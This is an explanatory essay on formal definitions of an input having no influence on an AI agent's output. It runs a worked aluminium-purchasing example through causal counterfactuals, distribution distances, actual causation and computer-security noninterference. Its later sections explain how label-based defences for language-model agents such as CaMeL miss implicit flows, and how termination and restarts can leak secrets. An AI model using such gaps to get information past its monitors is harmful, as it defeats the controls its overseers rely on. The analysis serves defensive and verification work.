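# Defining and checking that an agent's output was not influenced by an input

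## What it means to say that an input had no influence

On the most common reading, an input had no influence on an output if the output would have been the same without it. Researchers in computer security, data privacy and machine learning have each built formal definitions on this idea, because people often need a system to act as though it had never received some information, such as a confidential file, a stranger's web page or a record that its owner has asked to withdraw. To check this, one has to specify a situation that did not happen, in which the input was absent, and compare it with the real one. This is harder when the system is an agent built on a language model, because it works in many steps and chooses partly at random.

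Suppose an agent buys aluminium sheet for a manufacturer, and a vendor offers it a paid market report on trial. The agent reads the whole report, which forecasts a shortage, decides it is not worth the fee and declines to buy it. The terms of the trial now require the agent to make the bid for aluminium that it would have made without the report. Let X be the input that must have no influence (here, the report) and Y the output that X must not influence (here, the bid). Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues built a simulated marketplace with a similar set-up, where buying agents read documents before paying and erase the ones they decline (*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, 2024). In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), the buyer's final decision likewise depends only on information it has bought.

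### From a context to a bid

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each stored as an integer that identifies an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The input sequence of tokens is called the context, or prompt. The model is a long calculation, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the calculation goes. Training sets the weights, and they normally don't change while people use the model.

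Given a context, a language model calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate step draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the sequence. Both steps repeat until the token drawn is one that marks the end. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, accordingly describes a language model as a family of output distributions, one for each prompt. Each distribution gives the probability of every possible output. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, the output is, at least approximately, a fixed function of the prompt.

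An agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Each new prompt begins with the old one, so a document added at the third call is still part of the input at the thirtieth. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. The list includes an encrypted item that outsiders can't read,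 which preserves what Bolin calls the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

The market report can influence the bid in several ways. Its text is in the context. After reading it, the agent may also have written "supply looks tight" in a memory file or asked a second supplier for a quote, and a summary of the conversation may keep the gist of the report after the text is removed. *Derived content* is the text, memory and changes in the world that the agent produced after reading an input X. It can carry the effect of X into a context where X no longer appears.

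### Interventions and counterfactuals

To work out what the bid would have been, we need a description of how bids are produced. A structural causal model is a list of variables, some of which have equations that compute their values from their direct causes. Pearl treats the variables without equations as background conditions in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013).

A small model of the purchasing agent has two background variables. One is the public price of aluminium, which is either rising or steady. The other is U, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which represents the randomness in token sampling. The model's two equations, with invented numbers, are:

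- X is the report if the price is rising, and nothing if the price is steady. (The vendor only offers trials in rising markets.)
- Y is a high bid of $110 a sheet if U falls below a cut-off, and a low bid of $100 otherwise. In a rising market the cut-off is 0.6 with the report in the context and 0.3 without it. In a steady market it is 0.1.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the system's mechanisms unchanged. Pearl does this by replacing the variable's equation with a constant, an operation written do(X = x). Here do(X = nothing) removes the vendor's rule about trials. In a rising market, the probability of a high bid then drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

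Past bids would give a different figure. The agent bid high in 60% of runs with the report and 10% of runs without it, but part of that gap is due to the price, since the agent got the report only in rising markets. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, explain the difference between observing a value and setting it with the example of a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs. A programmer can learn something about the inputs that led to a variable's value by reading it, but not by overwriting it, which changes only what the program goes on to compute from it.

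A counterfactual is about one particular run. Suppose the price was rising, the agent read the report, and it bid $110. Would it have bid $110 without the report? Pearl answers such questions in three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to narrow down the background conditions. A high bid with the report in the context means that U was below 0.6.
2. Action: replace the equation for X with "X is nothing".
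3. Prediction: solve the altered model. A high bid now needs U below 0.3, and half of the range from 0 to 0.6 satisfies that.

The answer is "with probability one half", but this assumes that low values of U favour a high bid both with the report and without it. Suppose instead that, in a rising market without the report, the agent bids high when U is 0.7 or more. The chance of a high bid is still 0.6 with the report and 0.3 without it, so we could not distinguish this model from the original by sampling any number of bids. But now a run that gave a high bid with the report would certainly have given a low one without it. Beckers constructs a general case of this kind, in which the same output probabilities are compatible with a counterfactual probability of either 0 or 1.

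Beckers avoids this problem by treating the token draws as truly random, so nothing about the actual draw carries over to the counterfactual world. The counterfactual output is then whatever the model produces when it is run again on the other prompt, and the probability of the high bid is 0.3. A practical advantage is that this needs no access to the model's internals. Other researchers infer the noise behind the actual tokens and reuse it in the counterfactual run. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that this always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that actually came out, much as Pearl's three steps raised the probability of the high bid from 0.3 to 0.5. Which treatment is right seems to depend on the purpose. The shared noise matters to someone who wants to know whether the report caused this particular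 bid, but not to someone who wants to know how the agent tends to bid without the report.

### The distance between two output distributions

Answering questions about tendencies requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. One such measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each individual outcome. University of Toronto's *Worksheet* on couplings gives both the definition and this formula.

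In a rising market, the agent bids high with probability 0.6 and low with probability 0.4 when it has the report. Without the report the figures are 0.3 and 0.7. The distance is therefore

½ × (|0.6 − 0.3| + |0.4 − 0.7|) = 0.3.

A distance of 0 would mean that the two distributions are identical, and 1 would mean that they never produce the same bid. At a distance of 0.3, an outsider who sees a single bid can guess whether the agent had the report with at most 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for blind guessing, if both cases are equally likely beforehand. The best strategy is to guess "report" for a high bid and "no report" for a low one.

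The distance is also the smallest share of paired runs that can disagree when each run with the report is paired with one without it, in any way that preserves the two distributions. This result is called the coupling lemma, and the lecture notes *STATS 217* state it and apply it to this two-outcome case. If the agent bids high when U is below 0.6 with the report and below 0.3 without it, the paired bids differ 30% of the time, which is the minimum. If the agent without the report instead bids high only when U is 0.7 or above, they differ 90% of the time. A distance of zero therefore guarantees that some pairing exists in which the report never changes a bid, but the agent's actual workings may follow a different pairing.

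### Five blanks in every definition

Definitions of "not influenced" generally say that an input X had no influence if replacing X with a baseline, while leaving everything else alone, keeps what a given observer sees the same or nearly the same. A complete definition must specify what counts as X, what replaces it, who observes the output, whether the comparison is between single runs or between distributions, and how close the results must be.

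Two of the best-known definitions provably fit this causal template. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues showed in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) that a system violates probabilistic noninterference, a standard definition in computer security, exactly when a protected input can have a causal effect on the outputs an observer sees while the other inputs are held fixed. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) showed that differential privacy, a standard definition in data privacy, is equivalent to a limit on the effect of intervening on any single data point, whatever population the data come from.

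Anyone using the definition has to decide what counts as X. The report must be distinguished from the shortage it forecasts, because a coming shortage may also push up the public price, which the agent is free to use. Tschantz, Sen and Datta give a parallel example in which Ada and her son Byron both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's survey entry affects the result only through that entry, but changing her genes can also affect it through Byron's entry, since he may inherit the change and report it. Differential privacy limits the effect of Ada's entry but does not guarantee the same limit for her genes. Similarly, a rule that the report must not influence the bid leaves the agent free to react to the shortage if it learns of it from another source. The user of the definition also has to decide whether X includes the agent's notes on the report.

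The counterfactual baseline is what takes the report's place in the comparison world. It may be nothing, a neutral substitute, or a randomly chosen report of the same kind, and the choice can change the verdict. This vendor offers trials only when prices are rising, so an agent that finds a blank document marked "trial copy" still has a clue that they are. Removing the offer along with the text removes that clue. Differential privacy allows a person's entry to be empty, which represents a decision not to take part. Noninterference has no single baseline and covers every pair of values that the protected input could take.

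Whether an input had influence depends on who observes the output and where the system ends. The aluminium seller sees only the bid, but the agent's employer may also see its log, its memory file and the time it took to answer, any of which could differ even if the bid does not. Bolin notes that a software agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, rather than its final message. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues observe that Google's advertising system can satisfy noninterference on its own while Google and its advertisers together do not, because information may pass out to an advertiser and come back as an ordinary-looking input. A purchasing agent has the same problem if it mentions the shortage to a broker and later follows the broker's advice when it bids.

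We can test for influence by comparing single runs with and without the input, holding the sampling randomness U fixed, or by comparing the distributions of outputs. The two comparisons agree for a system without randomness, but they can give opposite answers for a language model. Suppose the agent bids high half the time whether or not it sees the report. The distance between the distributions is zero, yet the report might reverse the bid in every run, if the values of U that produce a high bid with the report produce a low bid without it. Only a definition that compares runs would detect this, and applying it requires knowledge of the sampling process that outsiders rarely have.

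A definition of no influence must specify how close two output distributions have to be. It may require exact equality, a total variation distance below some threshold, or a cap on the ratio between two probabilities. It must also specify when two outputs count as the same. "$110" and "one hundred and ten dollars" are different tokens but the same bid. Identical outputs can also mean different things. In a text adventure used by Pona and colleagues, option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. They therefore compare actions by meaning, which requires a person or another model to judge what each action means.

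### Four places for the market report

Which definition fits depends on where in the system the report sits.

- If the report is labelled data that the agent handles as it works, carrying a mark of where it came from, the fitting definition is noninterference, under which changing a protected input never changes what a given observer sees.
- If the report is one record among many in a database behind the bid, the fitting definition is differential privacy, which limits how far any one record can change the probability of any output.
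- If the report was in the model's training data, so that its effect lies in the weights, the fitting definition is the retrain standard, under which the model after deletion must match one trained from scratch without the report.
- If the report was in the context and someone has since deleted it, the fitting definition is context removal, which means producing the bid from a context where the report does not appear, much as the models in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) pass a question to a copy of themselves that never receives the redacted facts.

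## Where "the output would have been the same" and "the input had no influence" come apart

All four definitions rest on one short argument:

1. An input influences an output by making a difference to it.
2. If the output would have been the same without the input, the input made no difference.
3. So if the output would have been the same without the input, the input had no influence.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the opening premise its best-known form in 1973: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Hume defined causes similarly in 1748. The argument is valid, but in some cases its conclusion looks wrong, and in other cases "the same" and "without the input" can each mean several things.

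### A newspaper with the same forecast

Suppose a newspaper article in the agent's context forecasts the same aluminium shortage as the vendor's report, and the agent always bids $110 if it has seen at least one shortage forecast and $100 otherwise. Deleting either document alone doesn't change the bid, so by the argument above neither had any influence. But deleting both lowers the bid to $100, and it is odd to say that neither document influenced the bid when the two together did. This is called overdetermination, in which two causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect.

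In preemption, one cause produces the effect and a backup is never used. Suppose the agent reads the report first and opens the newspaper only if it still has no forecast. It finds the forecast in the report and bids $110. Without the report, it would have opened the newspaper and bid $110 anyway. The deletion test again finds no influence, although the agent got its forecast only from the report.

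Lewis accepted that causes can fail the deletion test. In his theory, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and a chain of such dependences links a cause to its effect. Suppose that after reading the report the agent writes a note about the shortage, skips the newspaper and moves on to pricing. The note depends on the report. The bid depends on the note, because if the note vanished after the agent had moved on, it would be too late for the agent to open the newspaper. The report therefore caused the bid, even though the bid would have been the same without the report.

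The chain of dependence breaks if the backup keeps running until the bid is sent. Suppose two copies of the agent work in parallel, one from the report and one from the newspaper, and whichever finishes first sends the bid. The copy with the report finishes a second earlier and sends it. If that copy had stalled at any stage, the other would have sent the same bid, so the bid doesn't depend on any step between the report and the bid. In the standard example of this "late preemption", Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later.

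One possible fix is to count a bid sent a second later as a different event. Lewis resisted this because it produces too many causes. For example, a big dinner that slows a poison would become a cause of the victim's death. In his 2000 theory, one event instead influences another if changes in whether, when and how the first happens would change whether, when and how the second happens. For the overdetermined bid, this means editing the report as well as deleting it. If the agent trusts the vendor over the newspaper, a report that forecast a surplus would have led to a low bid, so the report had influence. Critics argue that this standard also counts too many causes. Rain in December may delay a forest fire from January to February, but we would not ordinarily call the rain a cause of the fire.

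### Holding the backup fixed

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, consider a house that burns down in fire A just before fire B would have reached it. Many juries, they note, would call fire A the actual cause. Their solution is to hold the backup fixed and then vary X. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. The fact that X has the value x is an actual cause of an outcome in a particular run if:

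1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had taken some other value while a suitable set of other variables kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets these conditions. (This strips out irrelevant facts when X combines several.)

The set of other variables can be empty, so an input still counts as a cause whenever deleting it alone would have changed the output.

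In the preemption case, we hold fixed the fact that the agent did not open the newspaper. If we then remove the report, the agent has no forecast and bids $100, so the report caused the bid of $110. The newspaper did not cause it, because removing the newspaper leaves the bid at $110 whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

Overdetermination is less clear. The agent read both documents, so we can't hold the newspaper fixed as unread. Earlier versions of the definition let us suppose the newspaper was absent, which makes each document a cause. Under Halpern's version, only the two together are a cause, and each document is part of it. But the answer changes if the model also includes variables for whether the agent reached its bid from the report alone, the newspaper alone, or both. If we hold the two "alone" variables at "no" and remove the report, the agent no longer makes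 the high bid, so the report is a cause by itself. Halpern regards this as a virtue, since someone who includes such variables presumably cares about the mechanism.

The dependence on the model is harder to defend in other cases. Suppose the report leads the agent to use one pricing tool instead of another, and both tools return $110. If a single variable records which tool the agent used, the report is not a cause of the bid. If each tool has its own yes-or-no variable, the report is a cause, because we can hold the other tool's variable at "no" and remove the report, and then neither tool runs. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which a train can reach its destination by either of two tracks, and responds that a world where the train takes neither track is abnormal. Andreas and Guenther (2022) see a fault in principle, arguing that the strategy counterfactual accounts use to solve overdetermination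 and preemption is what gives the wrong results for such switches.

This is a practical difficulty for an agent built on a language model. The model processes both documents in one long calculation, and no obvious variable records which of them it relied on. Two auditors with the same access could build different causal models and disagree about whether the agent used the report.

### Whether sameness of outcome is enough

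The aluminium seller may not care about this distinction. It receives a bid of $110 either way, so the agent has gained no advantage over it from an unpaid report. The terms of the trial also require only the bid that the agent would have made otherwise. The vendor might object if it wanted payment whenever a buyer relied on its forecast, because in the preemption case the agent relied on the forecast and paid nothing.

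A case with cancelling effects supports the seller's side. Suppose the report raises the agent's bid by $10, and the employer's software subtracts $10 whenever a trial report is present. The bid is $100 with or without the report, so the corrected agent did what the trial required. Yet the report counts as an actual cause of the bid, because removing the report while keeping the correction would give $90. Halpern describes a similar case, in which a bodyguard's antidote neutralises a poison that the assassin added only because of the antidote. All three versions of the definition of actual causation make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, and he grants that this seems unreasonable. Sameness of outcome therefore looks like the better standard for a rule about how an agent treats other people, while a rule against using the report at all needs something closer to actual causation.

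### When every run changes but the distribution does not

Now suppose the agent's bid also depends on a fair coin toss. Let X be 1 if the report is in the context and 0 if it is not, and let K be the result of the toss, also 0 or 1. The agent bids high when X and K differ and low when they match. If Y is 1 for a high bid and 0 for a low one, then Y = X XOR K, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ.

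| | K = 0 | K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No report (X = 0) | low | high |
| Report (X = 1) | high | low |

Each row contains one high bid and one low bid, so the chance of a high bid is one half with or without the report, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0. But in each column the bid changes when X changes. Comparing runs therefore reveals an influence that comparing distributions misses.

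Someone who sees only the bid learns nothing about X, but someone who also holds K can recover X exactly, since X = Y XOR K. This scheme is the one-time pad from cryptography, with K as the key. The agent's operator may well hold K, for instance in a log of random seeds. This operator observes the pair (Y, K), and the distributions of that pair with and without the report are at distance 1. A distributional definition can therefore handle this case if it counts K among the things the observer sees.

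Lewis's treatment of chancy events gives the same result as comparing only the bids. On his account, an event depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without the cause. The chance of a high bid is one half with or without the report, so the high bid does not depend on the report.

Bids alone can't show whether an agent works this way, because an agent that ignored X and bid high whenever K is 1 would also bid high exactly half the time in both conditions.

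### Re-running a language model with the same seed

In a language model, K corresponds to the numbers that the sampler uses to draw tokens. A computer usually generates these numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who controls the seed may therefore seem able to replay "the same run without the report" and see what changes.

But the result also depends on how the sampler turns numbers into tokens. One common method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number U. Suppose the only possible tokens are "high" and "low", and the probability of "high" is 0.51 with the report and 0.49 without it.

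- If "high" always comes first on the line, the two runs differ only when U falls between 0.49 and 0.51, which happens 2% of the time.
- If the program puts the likelier token first, "high" comes first with the report and "low" comes first without it. The boundary is at 0.51 in both cases, so the same U gives opposite bids in every run.

Both methods give the same two output distributions, which are only 0.02 apart. A replay with the same seed can therefore show a change in 2% of runs or in all of them, depending on a software detail unrelated to the report. Beckers makes the related point that if the seed comes from the clock, what the model "would have" written on a different prompt depends on when the run took place.

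*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ordinary sampler with a Gumbel-max sampler, so that a run can be replayed with a new prompt. The sampler adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The counterfactual run uses the new prompt with the same random numbers. These numbers have to come from outside the model, because language models are stateless and keep no memory of how they produced earlier tokens.

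Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise is one of several ways to share randomness between runs. Suppose a model chooses among 1,000 outputs, all equally likely with or without the report. The probability that a given output would have been the same without the report depends on how we handle the randomness. Under Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise, it is 1, since neither the scores nor the noise changes. If we treat the draws as truly random and sample again, as Beckers prefers, it is 1 in 1,000. If the sampler shifts every choice by one place when the report is present, it is 0. The output distribution is identical in all three cases.

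"The same run without X" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the two runs share. Pona and colleagues offer another option, which carries over the kind of action the agent took (cautious or bold, say) but not the noise behind its tokens. They prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the noise gives the ordinary output distribution for the new prompt. It is reasonable to require this of any method, but all methods that meet the requirement give the same distribution, so sampling more outputs can't show which one is right.

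### What stands in for the missing report

The meaning of "without the input" also depends on what we choose as the alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was leaving the shop empty-handed, but not if it was paying for the same cake. Some philosophers conclude that causal claims always involve a contrast, in which one event *rather than another* caused one effect *rather than another*.

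The same thing happens with the market report. In a rising market, the agent bids high with probability 0.6 when it has the report. Suppose nine in ten reports in the vendor's catalogue forecast a shortage and affect the agent just as this one does. Suppose also that the rest forecast a surplus and cut the probability to 0.1. Four comparisons are then possible, again with invented numbers.

| In place of the report | Probability of a high bid | Distance from the actual case |
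|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no offer of a trial | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A blank document marked "trial copy" | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| A random report from the catalogue | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| The catalogue report that changes the bid most | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The figure for the random report is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the rule tolerates a distance of 0.1, the agent passes with a random replacement and fails with the other three. At a tolerance of 0.2, it also passes with the blank document.

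The first two rows differ because an agent can still infer from a blank trial copy that prices are rising. Random replacement measures only how this report differs from a typical one, so an agent that follows every report can pass if the reports mostly agree. Random replacement is therefore a good test of whether this report's particular contents mattered, but a poor test of whether the agent ignored the report. Deletion seems closest to the terms of the trial, but the vendor and the employer would still have to agree on whether to delete the offer too.

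*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice matters. It measured the influence of single sentences in a 14-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on ten difficult maths problems. One test stopped the model just before and just after a sentence, forced it to answer at once, and compared the answers over 100 attempts at each point. Sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effect. In another test, the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning and then finished its reasoning, again 100 times. In this test, sentences that made plans or expressed doubts had more effect than calculations, probably because an earlier plan often fixes the calculations that follow, leaving them little influence of their own on the final answer.

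The rewritten sentence had to differ in meaning because a model that has lost a sentence often writes much the same one again, and the comparison then reveals little. Bogdan and colleagues also tried leaving the sentence in place and blocking the model's attention to it (attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens). Blocking and rewriting gave measurements of sentences' effects on later sentences that had an average correlation of only 0.20. They consider this substantial because blocking isolates direct effects, rewriting also includes indirect ones, and the measurements are noisy. Still, an auditor using blocking and an auditor using rewriting could easily identify different sentences as influential.

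### When another input carries the same information

An agent can pass a causal test on every baseline and still produce bids that are closely associated with the report. Suppose the agent ignores the report. It bids high half the time when the public price is rising and a tenth of the time when the price is steady, whatever else is in its context, so removing or replacing the report has no effect. But the vendor offers trials only in rising markets, so the agent bids high in 50% of runs with the report and 10% of runs without it. If prices rise half the time, an outsider who sees a high bid but doesn't follow prices should assign a probability of 5/6 to the agent having had the report.

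Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, call the two properties causal irrelevance and associative independence. An input is causally irrelevant if the output distribution stays the same whatever value we set the input to. The output is associatively independent of the input if the output distribution is the same whatever value we observe the input to have. They prove that the two properties coincide if the input is statistically independent of the system's other inputs and each of its values has a nonzero probability.

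When the inputs are correlated, each property can hold without the other. The agent that ignores the report has causal irrelevance without associative independence. The reverse is true of an agent that, without the report, would bid high 30% of the time in steady markets and 50% of the time in rising ones. If the report makes it cautious in rising markets, so that it bids high only 30% of the time there too, its past bids show no association with the report. Yet removing the report in a rising market would raise the chance of a high bid from 30% to 50%.

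US discrimination law covers both concerns. Disparate treatment is, at its core, harm done to someone because of a protected attribute such as race, which is a causal matter. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group, which is a matter of association. A dispute in data privacy over correlated records divides along similar lines. Datta and colleagues also cite evidence that when applicants' criminal records are hidden, employers seem more likely to use race as a proxy for the missing information. Withholding an input can therefore make a decision depend more on whatever is correlated with it.

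For the trial, the causal property is the right one, since the agent is free to follow public prices. It would be too weak if the aim were to hide that the agent had ever received the report. It is also too weak if the correlated input is derived content, such as the agent's own note on the report. An auditor who deletes the report but leaves the note may get the same bids on a second run.

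## Noninterference in computer security

To avoid leaving the agent's note behind, we can delete the report from the record of everything the system received and rerun the whole system from the start, so that the agent never writes the note. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference this way for computers that several users share.

### Deleting commands from the history

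Their definition treats a system as a state machine. The machine starts in a fixed initial state, and each command from a user moves it to a new state. What each user sees depends only on the current state. A history w is a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it. Let see(w, o) be what an observer o sees after the machine has processed w. Let G be a group of users whose commands must have no effect on o, and let purge(w) be the history w with all of G's commands deleted. Then G does not interfere with o if, for every history w,

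see(w, o) = see(purge(w), o).

Suppose the purchasing system receives three commands. The price feed reports a rising price, the vendor uploads its report, and the employer tells the agent to bid. Purging the vendor's commands leaves the first and third, and noninterference requires that the aluminium seller see the same bid after these two as after all three. Goguen and Meseguer also allow a narrower purge that deletes only certain commands by certain users, so we could delete the vendor's uploads but keep its offer of a trial.

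An equivalent definition compares two runs directly. If two histories differ only in the vendor's commands, the seller must see the same thing after both. The first definition implies this one because purging the vendor's commands turns both histories into the same history, and the seller must see the same thing after each original as after the purged version. The second definition implies the first because a purged history differs from the original only in the vendor's commands.

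For systems that make random choices, Tschantz and colleagues use a probabilistic form. They add up the probabilities of all complete outputs that look alike to the observer, and require the resulting distribution to be the same for any two input sequences that differ only in protected inputs. The agent that combined the report with a coin toss passes if the observer is a seller who sees only bids, but fails if the observer is an operator who also sees the tosses. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes a weaker "possibilistic" form, which compares only the sets of outputs that can occur. An agent that bids high 99% of the time with the report and 1% of the time without it would pass, since high and low bids are possible in both cases.

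Checking every history one by one is hopeless, because there are infinitely many. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates a theorem of Goguen and Meseguer that replaces this task with conditions on single steps. First we sort the machine's states into classes that are meant to look the same to the observer. The system has noninterference if:

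1. The observer gets the same output in any two states of the same class.
2. The same command, applied to two states of the same class, leads to two states of the same class.
3. A protected command never moves the machine out of its current class.

The proof adds one command at a time and shows that the full history and the purged one always end in the same class. The agent's note on the report shows why the second condition is needed. Before the agent bids, a state with the note and a state without it look identical to the seller. But if the command to bid produces a different bid in each state, the states can't belong to the same class.

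The definition applies regardless of why the protected commands must have no effect. In the classic military use, they come from users who handle secrets, and the observer lacks clearance. For the purchasing agent, this would mean keeping the employer's maximum price from the seller. To protect trusted actions from untrusted data, we reverse the roles and check that the trusted action stays the same when we delete the untrusted inputs, as in the rule about the market report.

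Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with the observation that integrity (protection from bad inputs) mirrors confidentiality in this way. They also note that, unlike confidentiality, a system can damage integrity without any outside influence, by calculating wrongly. Noninterference could therefore show that the report did not affect the bid, but not that the bid was sensible.

### Why one run can't show a violation

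Suppose an auditor has a complete log of one run, in which the agent received the report and bid $110. The auditor can't prove a violation from this log alone, because the agent might have bid $110 whatever the report contained. Proving one requires a second run with a different report, the same other inputs, and a different bid.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) classifies noninterference as a hyperproperty, which is a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. A trace is the sequence of states that the system passes through in one run. A requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second is also a hyperproperty. Some other security rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", are trace properties, which we can check on each trace separately.

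For a deterministic system, two finite traces are enough to prove a violation of noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider call such a hyperproperty 2-safety, and define k-safety the same way for k traces. For example, if a system stores a secret in k pieces and must never reveal all of them across its runs, proving a violation may take k traces.

A system that passes the possibilistic test can become insecure when it loses some of its possible behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule about which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system passes. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original was allowed to do, but it reveals the secret. Setting a language model's temperature to zero can have a similar effect. If the bid depends on a single token, the agent that bids high 60% of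 the time with the report and 30% without it will always pick the likelier bid at temperature zero, which is high with the report and low without it.

A violation takes two runs, so we can look for violations in a single program that contains both. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) calls this self-composition. We write the program out twice, one copy after the other, and rename every variable in the second copy so that the copies can't affect each other. Both copies start with the same unprotected inputs, but their protected inputs may differ. The original program has noninterference if the observer's outputs always match at the end. This is an ordinary trace property of the doubled program, so standard program verification methods apply. Clarkson and Schneider prove that k copies are enough for any k-safety hyperproperty.

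### A leak through a branch that does not run

A program can leak protected data without ever copying it. Let `shortage` be true if the report forecasts a shortage, and consider these four lines:

```
calm = True
bid_high = True
if shortage: calm = False
if calm: bid_high = False
```

`bid_high` always equals `shortage` at the end, even though no line copies one into the other. This is an implicit flow, in which one variable affects another by determining which lines run. An explicit flow would be a direct copy, such as `bid_high = shortage`.

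Many systems try to catch leaks by tracking labels as the program runs. Suppose a tracker labels everything that comes from the report. It also labels a variable when the program assigns labelled data to it, or assigns anything to it inside a branch whose condition is labelled. The two possible runs then go as follows:

| | Report forecasts a shortage | Report forecasts no shortage |
|---|---|---|
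| Line 3 | runs; `calm` becomes false and gets a label | does not run; `calm` stays true, with no label |
| Line 4 | does not run; `bid_high` stays true, with no label | runs; `bid_high` becomes false, with no label because `calm` has none |
| Result | high bid, no label | low bid, no label |

The tracker misses the leak in both runs because part of the evidence, each time, is an assignment that did not happen. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace the example back to Fenton and Denning and show that CaMeL, a label-based defence for language model agents, has the same flaw. Self-composition catches the leak because the two copies end with different bids when `shortage` is true in the first and false in the second.

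To block implicit flows, we can forbid any change to an unlabelled variable inside a branch that depends on labelled data. A checker can read every branch and apply this rule before the program runs. The checker keeps a "program-counter label", which records whether reaching the current line depends on labelled data. It rejects line 3, because `calm` has no label. If the programmer gives `calm` a label, the checker rejects line 4 instead. If `bid_high` gets a label too, the checker forbids the program from sending the bid to the seller.

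After a branch ends, the program-counter label returns to its earlier value, since the program reaches the next line whichever branch it takes. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that this helps avoid label creep, in which labels spread until most results are too restricted to use. Trackers that work only at run time are prone to label creep because it is safest for them to treat everything after a labelled branch as labelled. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that sets the same bid in both branches.

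A tracker can enforce a version of the rule during the run by stopping the program whenever a labelled branch is about to change an unlabelled variable. Austin and Flanagan describe this as the no-sensitive-upgrade check in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*. In our example, if the report forecasts a shortage, the program stops at line 3 without sending a bid. Otherwise, it finishes with a low bid. But a seller who expects a bid and receives none can infer that the report forecast a shortage.

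### Runs that never finish

Most tools allow this last kind of leak. They enforce *termination-insensitive noninterference*, which, in its simplest form, requires that if two runs have the same unprotected inputs and both finish, the observer sees the same outputs. It does not limit what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes. To prevent that leak, a tool would have to prove that every loop ends or ban loops that depend on protected data, and both options exclude many useful programs.

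Askarov, Hunt and colleagues show in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that, under this concession, programs that produce output as they go can leak more than one bit per run. This contradicts the usual defence of the concession, which is that finishing or not finishing reveals at most one bit. Their example prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and goes into an endless loop as soon as it has printed the secret number, so the last number on the screen is the secret. Leading tools accept the program because the secret affects only whether there is a next number, not what that number is.

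Askarov and colleagues extend the definition to cover such programs and prove that a program meeting it can't leak a secret much faster than this slow search does. It can't reliably reveal a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length in bits. If the secret is also uniformly random, a polynomial number of outputs gives an attacker only a negligible advantage in guessing it. This result is reassuring for a 128-bit encryption key but gives little protection to an employer's maximum price, since a whole number of dollars up to $1,000 takes only about 1,000 outputs to reveal.

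Restarting a program is another way to get past the one-bit limit. Garby and colleagues note that an unmonitored loop can extract a whole secret one bit at a time by retrying the program after each stop.

The probabilistic form of termination-insensitive noninterference needs a more careful definition. Suppose that without the report the agent bids high in 60% of runs and low in 40%. With the report, it hangs in half of the runs where it would have bid low, so it bids high in 60% of runs, bids low in 20% and never finishes in the other 20%. The report affects only whether the agent finishes, so a termination-insensitive definition should allow this. But the share of high bids among finished runs rises from 60% to 75%, so a definition that compares only finished runs would forbid it. Garby and colleagues tried a definition based on finished runs and rejected it.

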